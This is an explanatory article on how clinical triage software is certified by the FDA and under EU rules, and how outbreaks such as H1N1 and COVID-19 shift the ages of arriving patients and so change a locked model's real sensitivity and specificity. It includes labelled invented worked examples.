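# Clinical triage models when an outbreak changes patients' ages: what happens to pre-market certification and how to detect it

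## Triage models and what is tested before they are sold

Clinical triage models are computer programs that rank patients or scans by urgency, or flag the ones staff should look at first. Hospitals use them in emergency departments, in radiology and on the wards. A company that wants to sell one as a medical device normally needs certification, which is a clearance or authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States and the CE mark in Europe. Most of the evidence for certification comes from running the model on a fixed sample of past patients, the certification test set, and counting its errors. The resulting figures remain fixed in the product's documentation. An outbreak of infectious disease can change the mix of hospital patients within weeks, including their ages, and the figures then come from a different group of patients than the one the model is sorting.

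### Where the software acts

Suppose a 71-year-old woman arrives by ambulance, feverish and short of breath. A triage nurse measures her pulse, blood pressure, temperature, breathing rate and oxygen saturation, enters "shortness of breath" as the complaint, and assigns her a level on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (immediate) to 5 (non-urgent). A triage model can use the same entries and her age to estimate how likely she is to need intensive care or a hospital bed, and the nurse sees this estimate before choosing a level.

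She then has a chest X-ray. An image triage program analyses it before a radiologist opens it, and moves it up the radiologist's list if it shows signs of a collapsed lung. Later, when her laboratory results come in, software connected to the hospital's electronic record recalculates her risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. If the risk passes a set level, a flag appears on her chart. Staff still make every decision about her treatment, but these programs affect how soon they get to her.

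Triage is hard partly because most patients are not very ill. *Emergency department triage prediction of clinical outcomes using machine learning models* covers 135,470 visits. The index placed 48.7% of patients at level 3 and only 1.9% at level 1, so a model that can rank patients within level 3 adds useful information. Of these visits, 16.2% ended in hospital admission and 2.1% in a critical care outcome. The median age was 46, and the middle half of the patients were between 29 and 60.

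Image triage is a narrower task. Under the US regulation, whose text FindLaw reproduces, the software notifies clinicians that a time-sensitive image is waiting. It does not mark a spot on the image or take any case off the list. Annalise Enterprise, a chest X-ray tool from the Australian company Annalise-AI, can raise a study's priority but never lowers it. Even so, each flagged study that moves up makes the unflagged ones wait longer, including any the model missed.

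Sepsis and deterioration alerts keep running throughout the patient's stay. The Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device uses 115 items from the patient's record, including laboratory results, vital signs, medications and the complaint at arrival, according to its clearance file (FDA, 2026). It recalculates within an hour of new data, so it can flag the same patient several times.

### Counting the errors

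A model of this kind computes a score and raises a flag when the score is above a threshold. Bayesian Health tested its device on 7,732 encounters with adults at four US hospitals, counting each emergency visit or admission as one encounter. A retrospective review determined which encounters had involved sepsis. Some of the counts below come from the file, and the rest follow by subtraction.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
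|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 185 | 48 | 233 |
| No sepsis | 784 | 6,715 | 7,499 |
| Total | 969 | 6,763 | 7,732 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly urgent patients whom the model flags, here 185 of 233, or 79.4%. Specificity is the share of non-urgent patients whom it leaves unflagged, here 6,715 of 7,499, or 89.5%. (The file lists these as positive and negative percent agreement.) Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are truly urgent, here 185 of 969, or 19.1%. It drops to 11.7% when counted per flag instead of per encounter, so a nurse who answers every flag finds sepsis roughly one time in nine. Sepsis was present in only about 3% of encounters, so even with a specificity of nearly 90%, the model flagged 784 encounters without sepsis and 185 with it.

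A septic encounter counts as "flagged" if a flag came within 24 hours before or after the onset of sepsis, so some of the 185 flags may have reached staff after the sepsis had begun.

All of these figures were measured at one threshold. The AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, is the probability that the model scores a random urgent patient above a random non-urgent one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. In the file that FDA (2025) published on Annalise Enterprise, the AUROC for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) is 0.984, but the model's errors vary considerably with the threshold. At a threshold of 0.200 the model caught 97.1% of pneumothoraces with a specificity of 88.2%, and at 0.400 it caught 90.7% with a specificity of 96.7%. The higher threshold reduces false flags from about 12 to 3 per hundred unaffected patients but increases misses from about 3 to 9 per hundred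 affected ones.

A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match the observed frequencies. Of a hundred patients each given a 10% risk, about ten should turn out to have the condition. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. Halving every predicted risk would leave the AUROC unchanged, but a hospital that flags everyone above 10% would flag far fewer people. Neither Annalise-AI nor Bayesian Health reports calibration in its public summary.

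### From intended use to clearance

FDA created a category for image triage software in February 2018 at a manufacturer's request, and FDA (2020) later added it to the Code of Federal Regulations as 21 CFR 892.2080. These products are in class II, the middle of three US risk classes. New ones usually take the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. Annalise Enterprise, cleared by this route in April 2025, is a convenient example because its file is short and mostly clear.

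The manufacturer first writes down the intended use, which is the task, patients and setting that the certificate will cover. Annalise-AI listed five findings on chest X-rays: pneumothorax, its more dangerous form tension pneumothorax, fluid around the lung, free air in the abdomen, and compression fractures of the spine. The users are clinicians qualified to interpret chest X-rays, and they may not rely on the output to rule a finding out. The only age limit is that patients must be "22 years or older", so a hospital whose X-ray patients average 40 and one whose patients average 80 are both within the intended use.

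Annalise-AI tested its model on 3,252 consecutive cases from four US hospital network sites, separate from the 750,000 or more studies it had used for training. The cases formed four cohorts, with mean ages from 62.2 to 67.4. The youngest patient was 22 and the oldest, depending on the cohort, between 99 and 105. These patients were much older than the emergency patients described above, whose median age was 46. The age mix depends on where in the hospital the software is used. The company had gathered the cases for three earlier submissions, with file numbers from 2021 and 2022, so the images were probably more than two years old by the day of clearance.

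The regulation requires enough cases from "important cohorts" to estimate performance, with a confidence interval, for each. Its examples are cohorts defined by clinically relevant confounders, effect modifiers, associated diseases and image acquisition characteristics. Age is not listed, though FDA could well treat it as a confounder. Annalise-AI's public summary gives the mean and range of ages but no accuracy for any age band. FDA's reviewers may have seen more data than the summary contains.

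Each case in the test set then needs a correct answer, called the reference standard. For Annalise Enterprise, two board-certified US radiologists annotated each X-ray without seeing the model's output, and a third settled disagreements. Sepsis is harder to label because doctors often disagree about when it began or whether the patient had it. Bayesian Health used a computer to screen out encounters that showed no signs of infection and organ dysfunction. Physicians reviewed the rest and rechecked a portion of those the computer had screened out. In both cases the model's accuracy was measured against physicians' judgement, so any mistakes the physicians made affect the reported accuracy.

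Manufacturers usually fix acceptance criteria in advance. *BriefCase-Triage* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that summarizes FDA files, describes Aidoc's test of a program that looks for brain aneurysms on contrast CT. The test used images from six US sites, and the goals were 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. Aidoc measured a sensitivity of 87.8% (95% confidence interval 83.1 to 91.6) and a specificity of 91.6% (87.9 to 94.5). A confidence interval is the range of true values that fit the sample reasonably well. The file for another Aidoc program, which looks for several findings on body CT, includes the same 80% goal and also requires an AUROC above 0.95. For that program, Innolitics lists a pivotal study of 280 cases for shoulder fracture or dislocation. Annalise-AI's summary, however, states no acceptance limits for accuracy.

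The regulation also requires evidence of "effective triage", such as a shorter time until a clinician reviews the image. Annalise-AI met this requirement with a bench study of 303 positive cases, in which the software took an average of 42.3 seconds to return a result. The study did not measure how much sooner a radiologist opened the image or a patient got a chest drain.

After its review, FDA issues a letter and publishes it with the manufacturer's summary, which is the document a hospital can look up. Some summaries are written more carefully than others. In one sentence of its summary, Annalise-AI describes its chest X-ray tool as triaging "non-contrast brain CT studies", evidently a leftover from another submission.

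FDA can clear a device that misses its developer's acceptance criteria. Bayesian Health wanted the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. Its device met the goal for specificity, but sensitivity was 79.4%, with an interval from 74.2% to 84.6%, so even the central estimate was below 80%. The device needed to catch about 198 of the 233 septic encounters to meet the goal, and it caught 185. FDA still cleared it based on, in the file's words, "the totality of device performance", including its performance per flag.

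The same file reports no statistically significant difference in performance by age, but this is weak reassurance with so few septic patients. Three equal age bands would each hold about 78 of the 233 encounters. At a sensitivity near 80%, two such bands would have to differ by 12 or 13 percentage points for the difference to be significant, and a true gap of ten points would be missed more than half the time.

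In the European Union, Regulation (EU) 2017/745 requires most triage software to have a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a member state designates to examine manufacturers' technical files and quality systems. The manufacturer then puts the CE mark on the product. The manufacturer must also write a clinical evaluation showing that the device achieves its stated performance and that its benefits outweigh its risks, but does not normally have to match a predicate. As adopted in 2017, the regulation limits a certificate to five years. It requires a public summary of clinical performance only for implants and for class III, the highest risk class, so outsiders often cannot find out how old the test patients were for a CE-marked triage model.

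### Software without a certificate

In December 2016 Congress excluded decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work from ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single laboratory result. It must offer recommendations to health professionals without directing their decisions. Professionals must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

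FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, sets out the agency's current reading of these criteria and replaced a version three weeks old. This guidance is not binding, but it is unusually specific about triage. Image triage software fails the first criterion. Software is also a device if it analyses patient information to detect stroke or sepsis and raises an alarm, monitors hourly oxygen and heart rate readings for signs of deterioration, or uses a radiologist's written findings to decide whether to transfer a stroke patient. In the alarm cases, FDA reasons that people under pressure rely too much on automated suggestions and have no time to check the basis for them, so it does not accept that software for a critical, time-sensitive task can meet the fourth criterion.

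Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, a consultancy's comparison with the 2022 version, shows that FDA moved the exclusion for time-critical decisions from the third criterion to the fourth and kept its substance. Some readers had taken the 2026 text to be more permissive because the line was gone from the third criterion. In one of FDA's examples, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules on software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, but if the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it is a device under active oversight.

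None of the examples quite matches a severity score at the triage desk. Vital signs taken once do not count as a signal pattern, so such a score might pass the first criterion. It would probably fail the fourth, since triage is among the most time-sensitive work in a hospital. The software sorts patients with heart attacks as well as those with sprained ankles and sore throats, which weakens any argument by a manufacturer that the task is not critical.

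On FDA's reading, the law exempts very little triage software from certification, but some has been used without it. The best-known case is the Epic Sepsis Model, which the US company Epic Systems includes in its electronic record software. In *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, Malcom reports that more than half of US hospitals were using it. Bobby Reddy Jr., head of the rival company Prenosis, told MedTech Dive that some companies were marketing AI products without authorisation. Prenosis had obtained authorisation in April 2024 for a sepsis score that later served as Bayesian Health's predicate.

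We can only infer whether Epic's model has FDA clearance from what others have reported about the market. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* reports that Bayesian Health's officials call their product the first FDA-cleared AI device to detect sepsis before a clinician suspects it. Healthcare Dive likewise reports that the other authorised tools require a physician's suspicion first. Epic's model is an early warning system that needs no such suspicion, so if the claim is right, it had no clearance in spring 2026. The claim calls for some caution because it comes from a competitor. Medical Device Network reports that a sepsis model from Mednition has a different status, the "breakthrough" designation, which gives a manufacturer closer contact with FDA during development and review but is not permission to sell.

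Outside tests of the Epic model came only after it was in wide use. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes an evaluation in which the model performed much worse than its developer had indicated. MedTech Dive reports that it predicted correctly "63% of the time", but the figure is an AUROC of 0.63, which measures how well the model ranks pairs of patients, not how many of its predictions are correct. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports later work in which the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data recorded before septic patients had received treatment or tests. Malcom reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once, which suggests that a change in patients could affect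 its performance. Leaving a model uncertified avoids an official figure that could go out of date, but it also leaves users with no agreed baseline for noticing a decline.

### What the certificate covers

A certificate of this kind describes average performance. Annalise-AI's 97.1% sensitivity for pneumothorax is an average over the pneumothorax patients in one cohort. If the model detects the condition more often in 25-year-olds than in 85-year-olds, that average depends on the ages of the patients in the cohort. Its confidence interval accounts for chance variation in sampling from the same population, but not for a change in the population.

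A certificate can be valid in two senses. It is legally valid if the company may still sell the model and hospitals may still use it. It is evidentially valid if its figures still describe how the model performs on the patients now arriving. A sepsis score might still be certified even though it became inaccurate last month, or it might be accurate but uncertified.

Under the US system, a 510(k) clearance has no expiry date, and a change in the patients, such as a shift towards older people, does not by itself invalidate or reopen it. FDA's letter to Annalise-AI refers the company to two guidance documents on when a change requires a new submission, and both are about changes to the device. The company has further duties once the product is on sale, such as reporting adverse events. Most certified models are also locked, which means their parameters stay fixed until the manufacturer updates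 them. The FDA (2026) database entry for Aidoc's brain aneurysm tool shows no predetermined change control plan, the advance approval that would let Aidoc make listed changes without a new application.

The papers sometimes state the limits of the evidence. Annalise-AI warns that performance may differ for fluid around the lung and free air in the abdomen if the patient lies prone, because its test set had only upright and supine patients. During COVID-19, hospitals turned many severely ill patients prone. Annalise-AI gives no comparable warning about age beyond the minimum of 22.

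### Three ways in which the patients can change

Any difference between the patients a model was tested on and those it now receives is a distribution shift. The usual way to classify such shifts uses a little probability notation. Let x stand for what is recorded about a patient, with age as the example, and let y be 1 if the patient truly has the urgent condition and 0 if not. The joint distribution P(x, y) describes how often each combination occurs, and it factors in two ways:

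P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

Here P(x) is the age mix of patients, P(y | x) the risk of the condition at a given age, P(y) its overall frequency, and P(x | y) the age mix among those who have it and among those who do not. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, define the types of shift by which of these distributions change and which stay the same. In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not, as when more 80-year-olds arrive but the risk at that age is the same as before. In label shift, P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not, as when influenza becomes more common in winter but the age mix of its patients stays the same. In concept shift (they write "concept drift"), P(y | x) changes, so the risk at a given age is different from before.

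In an invented example, initially 30% of patients are 65 or older, and the condition affects 2% of younger patients and 6% of older ones. The table shows how one version of each shift would look from the triage desk.

| | Patients 65 or older | Risk under 65 | Risk at 65 or older | Overall frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30% | 2% | 6% | 3.2% |
| Covariate shift: older patients double | 60% | 2% | 6% | 4.4% |
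| Label shift: the condition doubles | 31% | 4% | 12% | 6.4% |
| Concept shift: risk doubles for older patients only | 30% | 2% | 12% | 5.0% |

The condition becomes more common in all three shifted rows, so a hospital that tracks only its number of urgent cases cannot tell which shift has occurred. The age mix changes noticeably only in the covariate row. It barely changes in the label row, even though the risk at every age roughly doubles, and it stays the same in the concept row. Monitoring patients' ages will therefore detect the covariate shift but can miss the other two.

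The choice of x also matters. Dolin and colleagues distinguish a model's inputs from other clinical and demographic facts about the patient. A severity score usually takes age as an input, but an image triage model may not. A change in patients' ages then affects the image model only through how older chests look on an X-ray. One difference is more scarring, which Annalise-AI lists as a possible cause of lower specificity for pleural fluid.

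A change in patients counts as covariate shift only if the risk for a patient with given characteristics stays the same, and Dolin and colleagues note that one can seldom verify this without testing for it directly. The assumption is especially doubtful in an outbreak, because a new respiratory virus can bring in older patients and, in the same fortnight, change how much risk a fever or a hazy X-ray indicates.

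## How an outbreak changes the ages of the patients who arrive

An outbreak changes the age mix of arriving patients by making some people ill and keeping others away. The missing patients include people with unrelated problems and people who would have caught some other infection in a normal year. In spring 2020, their absence probably changed the age mix in emergency departments more than the arrival of patients with COVID-19 did.

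### Who falls ill, who comes and who stays away

The 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic brought younger patients to emergency departments. In *Impact of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza on Emergency Department Visits*, Schanzer and Schwartz (2013) estimated how many emergency visits in Ontario, Canada, were due to influenza by comparing weekly counts with the level expected without it. Among people aged 10 to 19, the estimated rate of visits due to influenza rose from 560 per 100,000 population in an average season to 2,000 in the pandemic. Among people aged 65 or older, it fell from 400 to 170.

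Age also affects whether an infected person goes to hospital. Hopkins, Kite-Powell and colleagues (2014), in *The Ratio of Emergency Department Visits for ILI to Seroprevalence*, compared an antibody survey in four Florida counties with the extra emergency visits for influenza-like illness in 2009. They estimated one visit for about every 20 infections in children under 5, and one for about every 144 in people over 64. The patients in the emergency department were therefore younger, on the whole, than the people who had caught the virus.

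Worry about an outbreak can bring patients to hospital before the virus is common in their area. *The Effectiveness of U.S. Public Health Surveillance Systems for Situational Awareness* describes 18 US emergency departments in the week of 27 April 2009, when H1N1 was widely covered in the news but probably still rare among the people those hospitals served. Visits by children rose 19.7% in a week, while visits by adults rose 1.0%. The share of these children whom doctors admitted fell from 23.2% to 17.6%, which is consistent with parents bringing in children who were less ill.

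In 2020 fear and restrictions had the opposite effect. *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Emergency Department Visits* (Hartnett, Kite-Powell and colleagues, 2020) compared four weeks from 29 March 2020 with the same weeks of 2019, using a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) surveillance network that covers about 73% of the country's emergency visits. Weekly visits fell 42%, from 2.1 million to 1.2 million. Visits by children aged 10 or younger fell 72%, and their share of all visits fell from 12% to 6%. Hospitals recorded about 18,000 visits a week with a COVID-19 diagnosis, while total weekly visits fell by nearly 880,000. Even if the true number of COVID-19 visits was several times higher, most of the change in patients' ages came from people staying away.

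Many of the children who stopped coming in were probably well. Distancing and school closures had interrupted the spread of ordinary viruses, and children's visits fell by 97% for influenza and 85% for ear infections. Their visits for abdominal complaints also fell, by 78%, which is harder to explain unless parents were choosing to stay home.

Health services can also change the ages of arriving patients by sending some people elsewhere. According to Schanzer and Schwartz, some jurisdictions opened influenza assessment centres in 2009, and many ran telephone lines that could arrange antiviral treatment without a hospital visit. If such services attract mostly young adults, the patients who still come to the emergency department will be older on average. When Schanzer and Schwartz wrote, nobody had measured the effect of online self-triage tools. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) note in *Nationwide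 Age-Specific Changes in EMS-Transported Emergency Department Visits in Korea* that Korean ambulance crews took a smaller proportion of patients with fever to hospital during COVID-19 than before.

The study covers 2.1 million ambulance arrivals in 2019 and 2020. Patients under 20 made up 9.3% of arrivals before 23 February 2020, when the government raised its alert to the highest level, and 6.8% in the rest of that year. Their share of all emergency visits fell more, from roughly 23% to 15 or 16%. These estimates combine the ambulance figures with the proportion of visitors who came by ambulance, which rose from 7.5% to 9.7% among children and from 22.3% to 24.4% among adults. The age shift would therefore have been much smaller for a model used only on ambulance patients than for one used at the triage desk of the same hospital. Some of the drop may be seasonal, because the earlier period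 contains two Januaries and the later one none.

### When a share rises because another group has gone

The share of an age group depends on everyone else. If a group's visits change by a fraction g and total visits by a fraction t, then

new share = old share × (1 + g) / (1 + t)

so a group that shrinks by less than the total ends up with a larger share. This happened to older patients in England, where Hughes, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Emergency department use during COVID-19 as described by syndromic surveillance*, counted daily visits to 109 emergency departments from 12 March to 26 April 2020 and in the matching weeks of 2019. Visits by people aged 65 or older fell by 39%, but total visits fell by 46.7%, so their share became 23.5% × 0.61 / 0.533, or 26.9%. There were fewer old people in the waiting room than a year earlier, and they made up more of it.

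Two more examples come from respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which causes lung infections mainly in infants and older adults. It almost vanished from Ontario in the winter of 2020/21. *Changes in hospitalizations and emergency department respiratory viral diagnosis trends* (Habbous, Hota and colleagues, 2023) compares RSV admissions of all ages in 2021/22, when the virus returned, with two seasons before the pandemic. *Pediatric Respiratory Syncytial Virus Hospitalizations, 2017-2023* (Fitzpatrick, Buchan and colleagues, 2024) follows Ontario's children under 5 through the much larger surge of autumn 2022. The table shows both sets of results alongside the English figures and the Australian H1N1 counts compiled in *Age Distribution of Cases of 2009 (H1N1) Pandemic Influenza* (Karageorgopoulos, Vouloumanou and colleagues, 2011). Some of the shares and yearly averages are calculated from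 the published counts.

| Patients counted | Age group | Share, before → during | Number, before → during | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All emergency visits, England, spring 2020 | 65 or older | 23.5% → 26.9% | 7,143 → 4,360 a day | Hughes and colleagues |
| RSV admissions at all ages, Ontario, 2021/22 | 6 months or younger | 30% → 39% | 1,114 → 890 a season | Habbous and colleagues |
| RSV admissions under age 5, Ontario, 2022/23 | Under 6 months | 47–52% → 39% | 1,049–1,248 → 1,960 a season | Fitzpatrick and colleagues |
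| Laboratory-confirmed influenza, Australia, 2009 | Over 65 | 12.2% → 3.1% | 927 → 1,393 a year | Karageorgopoulos and colleagues |

In all four rows, the share and the number move in opposite directions. In Ontario in 2021/22, infants made up a larger share of RSV admissions because admissions at 65 or older fell from about 1,220 a season to 382. (The 2021/22 count stops in March, but April to June had contributed only about 6% of admissions in earlier seasons.) A year later, infant admissions rose by more than half, but admissions of older children rose faster. The share of three- and four-year-olds among admissions under age 5 rose from 6–9% to 15%, and the median age rose from 5–7 months in earlier seasons to 11 months. A likely reason is that restrictions had left more toddlers who had never been exposed to the virus. *Impact of COVID‐19 Nonpharmaceutical Interventions on Respiratory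 Syncytial Virus Infections* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the same explanation for the virus's return in Suzhou, China.

To find out why its age mix has changed, a hospital needs the number of patients in each age group as well as the percentages. The English surveillance team's indicators were percentages of total visits, which produced false signals when total visits fell sharply, so the team published counts from 19 March 2020.

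### The ages of cases and the ages of everyone at the door

Only the English figures in the table describe all arriving patients. The other rows describe people with one infection, and a general triage model receives those people mixed with everyone else. If cases make up a fraction w of all patients, then

share among all patients = w × share among cases + (1 − w) × share among the rest

and when w is small, even a striking change in the ages of cases hardly registers. *Epidemiology of respiratory syncytial virus in hospitalized children over a 9-year period* describes an Italian children's hospital where patients over a year old rose from 21.5% of RSV admissions before the pandemic to 39.5% after it. But RSV is a small part of what a children's hospital treats. At the 13 Canadian hospitals in *Pediatric respiratory syncytial virus hospitalizations, 2017 to 2022*, it accounted for 3.2% of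 all admissions before the pandemic and 4.5% in 2021/22. With RSV at 4.5%, the Italian change of 18 points would move the age mix of all admitted children by about 0.8 points.

The fraction of emergency visits caused by an outbreak can change quickly. Schanzer and Schwartz estimate that H1N1 accounted for 3% of Ontario's emergency visits from May 2009 to March 2010, but 30% in the peak week. During the pandemic, under-25s made up 74% of visits for influenza-like illness at the US clinics that report them to CDC. Suppose under-25s make up 35% of all other emergency visits. Their overall share would then rise to only 36% when influenza accounts for 3% of visits, but to 47% when it accounts for 30%, so an average over the whole pandemic would hide nearly all of the peak-week increase.

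Models with a narrow intended use are more exposed to these age shifts, because their patients resemble the outbreak cases more closely. Lu and colleagues enrolled children admitted to the Suzhou children's hospital with lower respiratory infections, whether or not they had RSV. The median age rose from 13 months in 2018–2019 to 22 months in 2021.

The number of patients can change greatly while their mix of ages stays about the same. Kene, Somers and colleagues (2025), in *Respiratory Illness-related Emergency Visits Among Children, COVID-19 and Beyond*, examined children's respiratory visits at 21 emergency departments in northern California. Monthly visits fell from 6,361 in February 2020 to 274 in April, and reached 10,638 in November 2022, the highest in the study. Yet children from 3 months to under 2 years made up 29% of these visits both before the pandemic and in 2020–2021, and 28%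 from 2022 to March 2024. Each period lasted about two years, so a brief shift in age could have averaged out. The figures also leave out adults, so they cannot show whether children became a smaller share of all emergency patients.

### How fast the ages changed and how long the change lasted

In England, visits began falling on 12 March 2020, as the government introduced its first distancing measures. In the United States, visits reached their lowest point in the week of 12 April, a month after the country declared an emergency. A hospital could therefore have had a normal age mix at the start of March and a very different one by mid-April.

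Adults returned to emergency departments much sooner than children. Adjemian, Hartnett and colleagues (2021), in *COVID-19 Pandemic–Associated Changes in Emergency Department Visits*, repeated the CDC comparison for the four weeks from 20 December 2020 and found adult visits 17% below the previous winter's level, but visits by children under 5 down 66%. *QuickStats* (2022), a CDC bulletin, reports that infants made 68 visits per 100 over the whole of 2020, down from 123 in 2019, while the declines among adults were not statistically significant. At a hospital in Changwon, Korea, Lee, Kyung and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Pediatric Emergency Utilization Trends Before and After the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found children's visits still below their old level at the end of 2023, which may be partly due to Korea's falling birth rate.

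The H1N1 wave was much shorter. About 30% of Ontario's cases in the autumn of 2009 occurred in a single week, compared with 15 to 20% in the peak week of a typical influenza season.

Ordinary seasons also change the ages of patients. Fewer children come to English emergency departments during school holidays. In Suzhou before the pandemic, almost none of the children admitted with lower respiratory infections in June had RSV, compared with about 40% in December. These changes recur at roughly the same time each year, so comparing with the same weeks of an earlier year removes most of them. The CDC and English studies made this comparison (both English periods include the Easter holidays), so the halving of young children's share in the US was in addition to any seasonal change.

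The timing of the RSV swing was more unusual than its size, so a hospital that expects its winter patients in December may see them in October. In October 2021, 43.5% of the Suzhou children had the virus, compared with 9.3% in the Octobers of 2018 and 2019. Ontario's 2022/23 surge peaked more than a month early.

### What changes along with age

When the age mix of patients changes, the overall rate of serious illness can rise or fall without the rate at each age doing the same. In Ontario, 3.8% of emergency visits with a diagnosis of influenza or influenza-like illness ended in admission in ordinary seasons, compared with 2.8% in the 2009 pandemic. Schanzer and Schwartz found no age group in which the admission rate fell significantly, and at ages 45 to 54 it doubled, from 2.3% to 4.6%. The overall rate fell, making the illness look milder, because a larger share of patients were young,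 and doctors seldom admit young people with influenza.

Kim and colleagues found a similar reversal among Korean children who came by ambulance. Triage staff placed 47.9% of them in the three most urgent levels, down from 50.7%. After adjustment for age band, sex, insurance and whether the child was injured, the odds of an urgent level were about 5% higher than before. The unadjusted percentages did not show this rise because teenagers and injuries had become more common in the group.

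Among Korean adults, the odds of admission were still 19% higher after the same adjustment. The new age mix therefore does not explain this increase, and the chance of admission at a given age had also changed. If age is the characteristic and admission the outcome, this is concept shift as well as covariate shift, as defined in the previous section. Some of the increase may reflect hospital practice, since isolation rules and the supply of beds also affect who is admitted.

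People with minor complaints were more likely to stay away than the seriously ill. In England, the two most urgent triage levels rose from 10.7% to 13.0% of visits with a recorded level. In the US, the share of visits for cardiac arrest doubled while fewer people came in with heart attacks, perhaps because some waited too long. The pattern can reverse at a single hospital. The share of visiting children admitted at one in Changwon fell from 18.3% to 12.9%, while among Korean children arriving by ambulance it rose from 16.0% to 17.4%.

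Symptoms and vital signs, which many triage models use as inputs, change as well. The average breathing rate of the Changwon children fell from 27.6 to 23.8 breaths a minute. Some of this fall reflects the new age mix, since older children breathe more slowly, but the rate also fell within every age group, as respiratory diagnoses dropped from 21.3% to 6.0% of visits. Among children with RSV in Suzhou, fever rose from 37.7% to 60.9%, while wheezing fell from 55.7% to 42.9% and the need for oxygen fell from 19.0% to 6.9%. Older children with RSV are not always less ill, however. In Ontario's 2022 surge, the patients were also older than usual, and 13.9% needed intensive care, compared with 9.6 to 11.0% before the pandemic.

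Doctors also test for and record diseases differently during an outbreak. Schanzer and Schwartz estimate that doctors recorded influenza or influenza-like illness in 7% of the respiratory visits influenza caused in ordinary seasons, and in 38% during the 2009 pandemic, when they were looking for it. COVID-19 had no diagnosis code yet in March 2020, and Habbous and colleagues found an increase in Ontario's records of common cold coronaviruses that month, probably because hospitals had filed COVID-19 under those codes.

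## How a new age mix changes the certified error rates

Certified sensitivity is an average over the test patients, so a locked triage model can miss a larger share of urgent patients during an outbreak even if it works as well as before at every age. How much sensitivity changes depends on how much each age counts in the average.

### Two weighted averages

Divide N patients into age bands. Let p(a) be the share of patients who are in band a, u(a) the share of that band who are truly urgent, and s(a) the model's sensitivity in the band. The band contains N · p(a) · u(a) urgent patients, and the model flags N · p(a) · u(a) · s(a) of them. Adding up the bands and dividing flagged urgent patients by all urgent patients gives

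overall sensitivity = Σ p(a) u(a) s(a) / Σ p(a) u(a)

where Σ means the sum over all bands and N has cancelled out. Each band's sensitivity counts in proportion to the band's share of urgent patients, which can differ greatly from its share of all patients. Specificity follows the same rule among the non-urgent. If c(a) is the specificity in band a, then

overall specificity = Σ p(a) (1 − u(a)) c(a) / Σ p(a) (1 − u(a))

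In these formulas, s(a) and c(a) describe how the model performs, while p(a) and u(a) describe who came to the hospital. If a certificate gives only the two overall figures, a reader cannot separate the model's performance from the mix of patients.

### A worked example

Suppose a manufacturer tests a model on 4,000 patients, of whom 40% are 65 or older. All the numbers in this example are invented.

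| Age | Test patients | Urgent | Urgent and flagged | Non-urgent | Non-urgent and unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–44 | 1,200 | 60 | 42 (70%) | 1,140 | 1,083 (95%) |
| 45–64 | 1,200 | 120 | 102 (85%) | 1,080 | 972 (90%) |
| 65 or over | 1,600 | 320 | 304 (95%) | 1,280 | 1,024 (80%) |
| All | 4,000 | 500 | 448 (89.6%) | 3,500 | 3,079 (88.0%) |

The certificate would give a sensitivity of 89.6% and a specificity of 88.0%. The model raises 869 flags, and 448 of them are correct, so the positive predictive value is 51.6%.

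An outbreak then brings in many young adults, while older people stay at home. Of the next 4,000 patients, 60% are aged 18–44, 25% are 45–64 and 15% are 65 or over. Within each age band, the urgent share, sensitivity and specificity are the same as before.

| Age | Outbreak patients | Urgent | Urgent and flagged | Non-urgent | Non-urgent and unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–44 | 2,400 | 120 | 84 (70%) | 2,280 | 2,166 (95%) |
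| 45–64 | 1,000 | 100 | 85 (85%) | 900 | 810 (90%) |
| 65 or over | 600 | 120 | 114 (95%) | 480 | 384 (80%) |
| All | 4,000 | 340 | 283 (83.2%) | 3,660 | 3,360 (91.8%) |

Sensitivity has dropped by 6.4 points and specificity has risen by 3.8 points. The model is worst at finding urgent cases among young adults, who made up 12% of urgent patients in the test set and now make up 35%. It used to miss about one urgent patient in ten and now misses one in six. The number missed has risen from 52 to 57, even though there are a third fewer urgent patients.

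Staff would have trouble noticing this from the flags, because the extra misses are among patients without one. The model flags 583 patients instead of 869, and about half of the flags are still right (the positive predictive value is 48.5%).

The shift in this example is much larger than the one in English emergency departments in spring 2020, where the share of patients aged 65 or older rose by 3.4 percentage points. The same rise here, with the two younger bands shrinking equally, would raise sensitivity from 89.6% to 90.1% and lower specificity from 88.0% to 87.6%. A hospital could safely ignore changes of that size. A shift as large as the one in the example is more plausible for a narrow intended use or in a peak week.

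### How much accuracy really varies with age

The invented model is less sensitive and more specific in young adults, who are also the least likely to be urgent. This pattern is common in medical tests, and Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin explain why in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (2016). Illness usually lies on a continuum, and a test is most likely to be wrong about people close to the cut-off. In a low-risk group, people with the condition tend to be just above the cut-off, so the test misses more of them. Most healthy people are far below it, so few are wrongly flagged. In the paper's simulation of such a test, sensitivity and specificity could each vary by about 30 percentage points as the frequency of the disease changed.

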